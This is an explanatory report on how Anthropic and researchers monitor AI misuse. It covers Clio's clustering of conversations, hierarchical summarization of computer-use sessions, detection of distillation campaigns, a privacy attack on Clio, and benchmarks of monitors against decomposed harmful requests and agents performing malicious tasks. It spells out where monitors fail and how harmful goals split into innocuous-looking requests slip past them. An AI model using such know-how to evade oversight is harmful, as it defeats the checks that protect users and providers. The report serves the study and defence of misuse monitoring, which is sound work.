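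2. Another program turns that description into a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups conversations whose numbers are close together. The shed request would probably land near requests about greenhouses and fencing, even if the users phrased them differently.
3. A larger model reads 50 descriptions from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence summary of the group and a name of at most ten words. "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" is one of the sample names in its instructions.
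4. Claude sorts the groups into broader groups, and may repeat this several times. An analyst can then start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

Analysts browse the result as a list or a map. On the map, common uses of Claude tend to appear near other common uses, while unusual ones often form what Platformer calls "islands". The spam network appeared as an island of accounts that did almost nothing except ask for search keywords. Anthropic's reviewers then examined the accounts and concluded that they were working together.

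Clio also led Anthropic to a set of accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to several accounts reselling access to Claude. The sexual content itself broke the usage policy, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

Clio compares the meanings of requests, so it grouped some that a search for matching wording would have missed. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio processed 100,000 conversations for $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each, so the reviewers' time is probably the larger expense.

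### Privacy steps, and when Anthropic skips them

Anthropic also uses Clio for research on how people use Claude. In those runs, Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that describes each conversation has instructions to leave out names and other private details about people and small organisations, such as a business with 15 staff. Clio then discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. The model that summarises the groups has the same instructions, and a final automated check removes any group whose summary still contains private details.

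Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the final group summaries. The auditor is a language model, and it was right on 98% of 1,237 separate test examples.

When Anthropic searches for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Enforcement needs these changes because a minimum size could hide a small network, and Anthropic must identify an account to ban it. The privacy test is therefore weak evidence about the runs that catch spammers. Anthropic promises on a help page that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations, but this is true only of the research runs.

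All the published results come from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on part of its API traffic, excluding customers with zero data retention agreements. It did not publish those findings, so there is less evidence about API customers than about Claude.ai users.

### How accurately Clio sorts

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

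It did less well on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs or cheating at university, getting 84% right. The researchers think Claude's reluctance to deal with such material explains part of the drop. Some of the harmful topics also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

People then checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 descriptions accurate and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

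These are good results, but they measure how well Clio sorts by topic. They don't show its recall for coordinated misuse, since nobody knows how many networks it missed. Anthropic could estimate recall by adding invented networks to a sample of traffic and counting how many its analysts noticed.

### Errors that Clio exposed in other classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. Claude scored 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). For each group of conversations, the researchers compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

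That figure describes groups, so the two methods could agree on which topics are troubling but disagree about many individual conversations. Claude's scores are also an imperfect standard, though their rank correlation with human scores was 0.84 in a separate check of 200 conversations.

The disagreements were probably more useful to Anthropic than the overall agreement. In some groups, the classifiers missed violations:

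- They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which the policy forbade.
- They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes.

In others, they flagged people who had done nothing wrong:

- Job seekers asked for help with their own résumés. The classifiers may have reacted to the personal details, which also appear in requests to track or target somebody.
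- Programmers asked about security or networking.
- Players of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons discussed how much damage their characters and monsters could do.

Engineers can recognize and fix a systematic error more easily when they see a group of wrongly flagged résumés rather than just one. Platformer reports that Anthropic refined its classifiers after Clio revealed the Dungeons & Dragons problem. Such fixes lower the false positive rate, which matters most when misuse is rare.

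However, the comparison would probably not have exposed the spam network, because both methods judge each conversation separately and a request for keywords should look harmless to both. An analyst has to notice something else about the group, such as how many accounts are making nearly the same request.

### Summarising one user's activity

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site's software or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their ads.

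Anthropic's method first uses a model to summarise each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) and include screenshots. Each summary is a few hundred tokens long and covers the user's apparent intent, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one request to a model, which then writes a report on the overall pattern, usually across a single user's interactions. The report classifies any harm by severity and cites the interactions that best illustrate it.

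A report on the software tester might describe someone who clicks every button on one shop's website and writes up the errors. A report on the click farm might describe someone who opens hundreds of unrelated pages, clicks an advertisement on each and leaves. The second stage can distinguish the two only if the first-stage summaries record what was on the page as well as the clicks.

Anthropic's reviewers compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the final reports and used the results to improve the instructions, but they published neither figure, saying only that the reports were "highly reliable indicators" of how people were using the system.

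The method can also find harms that its instructions do not specifically mention, as when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from Anthropic's known testers, the most harmful activity it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Hierarchical summarization and Clio answer different questions, and Clio itself works differently in research and in enforcement:

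| | Clio for research | Clio for safety | Hierarchical summarization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose activity it combines | Many users' | Many users' | Usually one user's |
| What happens to very small groups | Clio discards them | Clio keeps them | Does not apply |
| Whether staff can identify accounts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who may read the original text | Nobody | A few authorised reviewers | Anthropic's Safeguards reviewers |

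### An outside test on computer-using agents

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried hierarchical summarization in a study of AI agents that use computers. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* introduces their set of tests, CUAHarm. They wrote 52 harmful computer tasks, such as turning off a firewall or stealing login details, and had nine models attempt them on an isolated machine. Four models then acted as monitors and judged whether each task was malicious.

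On average, the monitors caught 77% of the malicious tasks when they could read both the agent's reasoning and its actions. Hierarchical summarization improved on this by "up to 13%". At best, that is about five more tasks out of 52 if the figure is relative, or seven if it means percentage points. The gain was smaller with an older monitor. Tian and colleagues call the method promising but consider monitoring unreliable.

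One of their examples shows why context matters. An agent's task was to secretly copy someone's pictures into another folder, ready for an unauthorised upload. A monitor given only the copying commands classified them as harmless, which is reasonable because a backup uses the same commands, but a monitor that was also given the task and the agent's reasoning flagged them.

All 52 tasks were malicious, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test can't show whether the extra detections came with more false alarms. CUAHarm also covers a different kind of misuse from a click farm. Each of its tasks is harmful in itself, and most runs finished within ten steps, while Anthropic designed its method partly for harm that appears only over many interactions. The small gain is a reason for caution about the method, but it doesn't show how well the method finds click farms.

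### What grouping misses

The fake review seller from the opening example would be hard to find with Clio. Clio would put the seller's requests in the same group as those of honest diners, under a name like "Write positive restaurant reviews". The group wouldn't surprise an analyst unless it suddenly grew or a few accounts supplied most of its requests. The spam network was easier to find because it filled a group of its own.

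Hierarchical summarization is better suited to detecting the review seller, because it would put forty reviews from one account side by side. If the reviews come from several accounts, Anthropic first needs to link those accounts.

Clio also relies on repetition, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A single-request classifier is better for such cases if the harm is visible in the text. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio can't determine what users intend, observe what they do with the text afterwards, or prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

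Conversations that cover more than one topic are another problem for Clio, because it assigns each conversation to a single group. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and then for a batch of fake comments, Clio may group the conversation with others about spreadsheets.

Clio analyses samples of past conversations, so its findings can lead to a ban, but only after the network has generated the text that exposed it. Other researchers have studied the separate problem of monitoring across accounts in real time.

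### Why people make the final decision

Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically punish accounts based on Clio's groups. Authorised reviewers look at the conversations first. When they use hierarchical summarization, they read the report, the interactions it cites and a random sample of others.

The error rates support this. In a group of 2,000 conversations, a 3% error rate would mean 60 that don't clearly belong. Many others may fit the topic but come from honest users, so banning everyone in the group could affect many innocent people.

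The names of the groups can mislead reviewers too. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The instructions tell Claude to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which favours recall over precision. Claude also tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. For example, it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". A reviewer who reads that name first may judge the conversations more harshly, so the random sample is a useful check.

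Human review limits how much Anthropic can enforce. Grouping requests lets reviewers assess a whole group at once instead of checking thousands of flags separately, so the same number of reviewers can cover far more traffic.

### Later use of the tools

In the months before the 2024 US election, Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and Anthropic staff reviewed the groups. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's current policy would allow much of this work.

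Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes more serious cases, in which investigators combined Clio and hierarchical summarization with classifiers. One commercial operation ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. It had Claude write comments and decide whether each account should like, share, reply to or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their content went viral.

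Another user was running a recruitment scam and asked Claude to make badly written messages sound like a native English speaker wrote them. Honest job applicants and recruiters often need the same help. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases but did not say which of its tools first flagged them, so the report is only weak evidence that any particular tool works.

By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside research groups design studies with it. The groups were from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received grouped results from about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves. When such a study finds violations, Anthropic passes the grouped data to its enforcement team.

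Anthropic used the tool again before the 2026 midterms, on 250,000 conversations from one week. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, while requests that broke Anthropic's election rules appeared in about 0.002%. A sample of this size would contain only about five such conversations, so the estimate is rough.

At that base rate, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag more than 500 conversations for each violation it caught. The true rate of election misuse may be higher, because a fake grassroots campaign whose operators request one harmless post at a time would probably not count as a violation.

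### The objection to analysing conversations in bulk

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would not expect the company to sort those conversations into groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may see Clio as invasive and trust AI assistants less because of it. Platformer also raises the concern that another company could use similar technology for advertising, persuasion or surveillance.

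Anthropic's main reply is that it has been open about the system. It published Clio's purpose, design and limits, and consulted civil society groups while developing it. It also argues that Clio makes Claude safer and that analysts can learn from grouped summaries without reading people's conversations. Finding wrongly flagged groups of conversations, it says, lets the company interfere less with honest users. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team behind Clio, told Platformer that the public should know how people use these models and what the risks are.

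This is a reasonable defence of the research runs if the privacy steps work. *Urania* (2025) points out that these steps are heuristic, meaning they rely on a model following instructions and not on a mathematical guarantee. It proposes a version with differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing any one person's data can change the published results.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that these privacy steps can fail. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and filled it with real public chats and invented medical ones. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues don't expect those measures to be enough.

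Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors spent two weeks examining the results of the three outside studies and could not identify any user. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies. The higher minimum will protect users better but hide more unusual behaviour from outside researchers.

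Unlike the auditors, who worked from published results, an attacker must influence the data beforehand. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know in advance which conversations a study will sample, and planted ones would have to be randomly selected from an enormous number. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a good deal about a study's design. Their attack became less effective as the number of conversations grew, so its success rate against the real service could be much lower than 65%.

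Neither result is much evidence about enforcement, where the surveillance objection is stronger. Safety runs deliberately omit two of the privacy steps, and staff can open the conversations behind a suspicious group. The privacy standard Anthropic gave the auditors explicitly excludes the company's internal use of the tool. Users therefore have to trust Anthropic's access controls, which outsiders have not checked in the same way.

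Anthropic can fairly answer that any aggregate monitor has to link a person's requests to each other or to other people's, and that reviewers who start from groups of conversations read far fewer private ones than those who start from random samples. An outside audit of the safety runs would make that answer more convincing, for example by reporting how many conversations reviewers opened and what share involved misuse.

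Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a plan to detect misuse in their traffic too, using data stored in cloud systems the customers control.

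## The copying of Claude through 16 million exchanges

Anthropic's published results from Clio cover its chatbot, but the largest misuse it has reported also came through the API. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) put the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Any harm comes from collecting millions of answers into a training set, since a single answer is almost useless for training another model.

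### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". For example, a shop that wants a small model to answer its customers' emails could send 50,000 typical emails to a large model, save the replies and train the small model to write similar ones. If this works, the small model answers such emails nearly as well as the large one, at a much lower cost.

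*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the term "distillation" now covers several methods. In the traditional version, the student often learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to all possible outputs. Developers today also train the student on pairs of requests and replies, and on the teacher's written reasoning where they can get it. They can also have the teacher score the student's answers and reward the student for high scores.

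Much distillation is legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

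OpenAI's usage policy forbids training substitute models on its outputs, and Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so it accused the three labs of breaking its rules on location and identity as well as its rule against developing competing models.

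### The data-analyst prompt

Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt from the campaigns. In it, the sender tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with the full reasoning. A finance department could write the same instructions. The reasoning is valuable as training data, but a manager checking the analysis would ask for it too.

The prompt was suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

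Repetition alone would prove little. A company with a data-analysis product normally puts the same instructions before every customer's question, so one honest account could send this prompt tens of thousands of times. Hundreds of unrelated accounts might also send it if a popular free tool included it. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts share payment methods, send synchronized requests and use variations of one prompt.

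### How much each account sent

The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. Over a month, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, which is ordinary for a programmer who uses a coding assistant.

That average hides large differences between the labs. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's share was about 1%. It gave no separate account totals for MiniMax or DeepSeek, but it said Moonshot had used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's accounts averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, at least five times the overall average, and the other two labs' accounts together averaged fewer than 600. A few very busy accounts may also have produced most of one lab's traffic, and these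 averages would hide that.

Daily rates can be calculated from later disclosures. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports on a letter to US senators dated 10 June, in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) then described campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

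| Campaign, or part of one | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | Up to about 850 |
| Zhipu, collection of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
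| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

The highest average is about 150 times the lowest, so volume per account is a poor signal by itself. An alarm set at 100 exchanges a day would have gone off for the average account in only two of these rows, and it would also have gone off for many honest programmers.

### What revealed the campaigns and what identified the labs

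Some of Anthropic's evidence came from the text of the requests and some from the circumstances in which they arrived. The company did not say which signal it noticed first, so the last column below is a judgment based on its description.

| Signal | Part of the text? | Probably most useful for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly repetitive prompts | Yes | Detection |
| Narrow focus on skills such as coding and tool use | Yes | Detection |
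| Requests to write out reasoning or to grade answers | Yes | Detection |
| Total volume and coordinated timing | No | Detection |
| Shared payment methods | No | Detection, by linking accounts |
| Network addresses and other infrastructure | No | Attribution |
| Request metadata | No | Attribution |
| Reports from other companies | No | Attribution |

The text of the exchanges probably contributed much to detection, because it showed what the accounts were collecting. Payment methods and timing showed that the accounts belonged together. Without that link, the repetition would have been much weaker evidence.

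To identify who was behind the campaigns, Anthropic relied almost entirely on other records, especially metadata, which is information that accompanies a request but isn't part of its text. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the campaign with the company's public product roadmap. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

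The text gave at most a hint about who was responsible. Some of the requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. That suggests a developer who has to comply with Chinese censorship, but many developers do.

By September, Anthropic was also using metadata to find accounts that belonged to services reselling access to Claude. This helped because labs usually reached Claude through such services, one of which had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic ran separate classifiers to detect attempts to extract training data.

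Resellers make it harder to tell which lab sent a request. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking a set of accounts may therefore identify the reseller rather than the lab, and the reseller's other customers may include ordinary users who aren't copying Claude. If Anthropic assigned all the traffic on such accounts to one lab, it would overstate that lab's total.

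Anthropic also reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and had kept answers for training. These requests came from people doing ordinary work, such as an engineer building an internal system for a state-owned company. A single-request classifier would correctly have found nothing wrong with most of them, because the misuse lay in who had forwarded the requests and why. Searching for repeated prompts would not have worked well either, since thousands of real customers ask about many different things.

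That finding is also awkward, because Anthropic described these cases using the contents of conversations from people who did not know they were using Claude. One had shared live login credentials, and another, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person.

### Honest work that looks similar

Suppose a university group wants to compare how well different models analyse data. It writes 10,000 questions, puts the same instructions before each one, asks for complete reasoning so it can find mistakes, and runs the full set over a weekend. It then asks Claude to grade other models' answers against a rubric. These requests would match every text signal in the table above.

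The group would still look different in other ways, since it would probably use one account under its own name and pay with the university's credit card. But if it publishes its questions as a benchmark, hundreds of other teams may send the same 10,000 questions from unrelated accounts, many of them on the day a new model comes out. The repetition, narrow focus and timing would then all point to a coordinated campaign that doesn't exist. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* proved that such lookalike groups limit what any detector can catch at a given false alarm rate.

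Sokhansanj similarly argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were so few compared with the other labs' that they may have been closer to the distillation Musk says AI companies generally do. On volume alone this is plausible, since running a 10,000-question benchmark 15 times would produce as many. But Anthropic's case against DeepSeek also rested on shared payments, synchronised traffic and metadata. In September, Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February figure. If that is right, the argument from low volume no longer applies.

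The harm to honest customers depends on how often Anthropic's detectors flag legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for the company's newest classifiers, and adds that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the classifiers block. If the classifiers flag 0.1% of legitimate requests and 90% of distillation requests, and one request in 1,000 belongs to a distillation campaign, about 47% of flagged requests are distillation. That share would be higher if distillation is more common, which is possible for a service that received nearly 3 million such requests in a day from one lab. Anthropic has not published how common it is.

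The same defences reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, according to early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the underlying figure, a 10- to 100-fold drop in the "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". This is a large improvement against the campaigns Anthropic knows about, but any campaign it has never noticed would be missing from the figures both before and after.

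Some defences don't require Anthropic to identify which customers are copying Claude. For example, Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. Honest customers also lose some detail as a result.

In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommended a more selective approach. They advised AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, among other signs, and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Altering responses is risky when the suspicion is wrong. The university group could publish a comparison based on altered answers and never find out, whereas it would notice a refusal.

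### The replies and the missing evidence

The accused companies have said little in public. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the February accusations without a reply from any of the three. When the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Alibaba had not answered its request for comment.

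After Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xia responded unofficially. Xia pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻. The dates are a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. Fable could still have played a smaller role, because a developer can add new training data when a model is nearly finished. In February, Anthropic said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

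*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims about K3, and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations. The lack of evidence is a problem for all of Anthropic's accusations. Readers can often look up the posts when OpenAI exposes an influence operation, but the result of distillation is inside another company's model, and the account records that would prove who was responsible are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls that would slow them down. The accusations may still be true, but outsiders have to take the figures on trust.

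Other American sources support the general claim. The three agencies named six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's September report, and listed GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets as well as Claude. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own account of the problem in 2026. These sources may not be fully independent, since the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data. The agencies' advisory also gives an inconsistent timeline. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. R1 came out at the start of that year.

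China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the day after the advisory appeared. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world, including by American companies, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distil Chinese models.

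### Whether distillation is misuse

Critics in the United States made a similar complaint about Anthropic. The company paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The critics ask why Anthropic's competitors shouldn't learn from other people's work without permission if Anthropic can. The comparison is fair about the training itself, but it doesn't excuse the false identities and stolen credit cards that Anthropic says are common in these campaigns.

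Anthropic mainly argues that copying Claude's abilities is unsafe because the copy lacks the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help achieve dangerous capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. It published no figures. The size of distillation's effect on China's AI industry is also unknown. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role in the wider sector. Sokhansanj wants a US government research centre to measure the effect before lawmakers adopt strong restrictions.

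Sokhansanj also argues that "theft" is the wrong legal description. Copyright doesn't fit because the AI company is not the author of what its model writes. Trade secrecy is doubtful because anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs. He accepted in July that the case would be different if distillers obtained reasoning that the provider keeps hidden, but said there was no evidence of that. Two months later Anthropic alleged that several labs had done so. If the allegation is true, the trade-secret argument is stronger.

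The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is a more promising route. Breaking a website's terms of service is generally not enough to violate it, but returning under a false identity after the provider has cut off access might be. The false identity also seems a better basis for enforcement, because a provider can prove from its own records that an account is fraudulent, without having to prove what a foreign lab did with the answers.

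The political response has gone further than the legal one. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum warning of "industrial-scale campaigns", and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions. China's commerce ministry said in September that it would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

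## Experiments with monitors that combine evidence across requests and accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI cannot count the misuse they missed, so researchers who want to measure recall create the traffic themselves. Because these researchers know which conversations are hostile, they can count how many of those a monitor misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

Most of these experiments concern cyberattacks, dangerous biology and other serious harms, not fake reviews or propaganda. They are useful here because the simulated users pursue a forbidden goal through requests that each look harmless.

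### Monitors that reread a conversation

The simplest monitor rereads the conversation whenever the user adds a request. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a version that needs little compute in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). A language model reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the monitor stops the conversation. A fourth request that looks innocent by itself can trigger a flag because of the three before it.

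*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests ten models as monitors and reports that small models with well-designed prompts beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost.

Pramod and colleagues reran the nine original prompts, along with other designs, on a new benchmark of about 6,200 conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. To cover harmful goals spread over several requests, they took 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from the earlier study. Each harmful task typically had seven requests. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tools' results. The main test used two versions of each harmful conversation, or 1,164 in all.

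The new benchmark also measures whether a flag comes at a useful moment. Its "harm window" opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message conversation, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag after the window is too late to prevent the harm, while an earlier one interrupts an agent that hasn't done any harm yet.

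The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, when each monitor may flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. The researchers chose the best threshold separately for each column.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% |
| The user's requests and the tools' results so far (one of the original prompts) | 94% | 14% |
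| The whole conversation, to judge what the tasks are for | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, to judge the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that the model first picks out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

When the monitor read the history, the share of harmful conversations it missed fell from 22% to between 4% and 7%. However, a 10% false positive rate is far too high for a real service, where misuse is rare.

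The monitors often could not meet stricter limits because they gave too many harmless conversations the highest possible score. At a limit of 2%, five of the six main tests with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. Four of the nine original prompts, all of which included worked examples, failed even the 10% limit. This is a little surprising, since such examples helped small models in the original study.

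The harm in this benchmark is also easier to see than in a request for a restaurant review. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, so most of them must contain at least one suspicious step. The recall figures leave out 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations because the model used to label them flagged no concretely harmful action. Those 105 are probably the closest to the misuse discussed here.

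### Early flags, refusals and cost

Most flags outside the harm window came before it. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparatory steps. Such flags are weaker grounds for action because honest users often take the same steps, though a provider may still want to stop an attack during preparation. The timing results are also somewhat optimistic, since the share of first flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average when the researchers fixed the thresholds in advance.

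The researchers also cut harmful conversations short at the point where the agent would first have done harm, and had it refuse instead. The monitor that judged the purpose of the whole conversation still flagged 82% to 99% of these, depending on the model. The researchers count these flags as false positives because there was no harm left to prevent. But a refused request can give investigators a useful lead, as in the campaign against Takaichi.

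Monitors tuned for one kind of misuse can fail on another. The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction reaches the agent through a web page, an email or another tool result. On these attacks, the monitor with 96% recall in the table had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. When the researchers asked it to judge the agent's latest action instead, the AUROC rose to 0.985.

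If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after each message, the total amount of text it processes grows much faster than the conversation does. With messages of equal length, it processes 55 messages' worth of text over a 10-message conversation and 5,050 over a 100-message conversation.

Asking the monitor to reason step by step cost far more and helped little. With Gemma 4, it multiplied the amount of text the monitor wrote by 49 to 80 and raised the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6, it multiplied the text by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered the AUROC. Using a smaller model saved money but reduced accuracy. On one version of the harmful conversations, a monitor with 2 billion parameters caught 88% at the 10% limit, compared with 97% for a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family.

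### Monitors that remember a user's suspicious requests

A user can also spread requests over many conversations, and rereading months of those conversations for every new request would be impractical. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that keeps only a short list for each user. The paper was previously titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.

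The researchers first built a process called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to produce questions that were both harmful and difficult. GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from WMDP, a public test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to give it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, and the researchers made another 15 on cybersecurity.

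The monitor had to recognise users who were working towards answers to these questions by asking smaller, harmless-looking ones. The harmless users asked similar smaller questions derived from the original WMDP test, which models answer freely. Telling the two groups apart is fairly demanding because the harmless requests are also technical and often cover related subjects.

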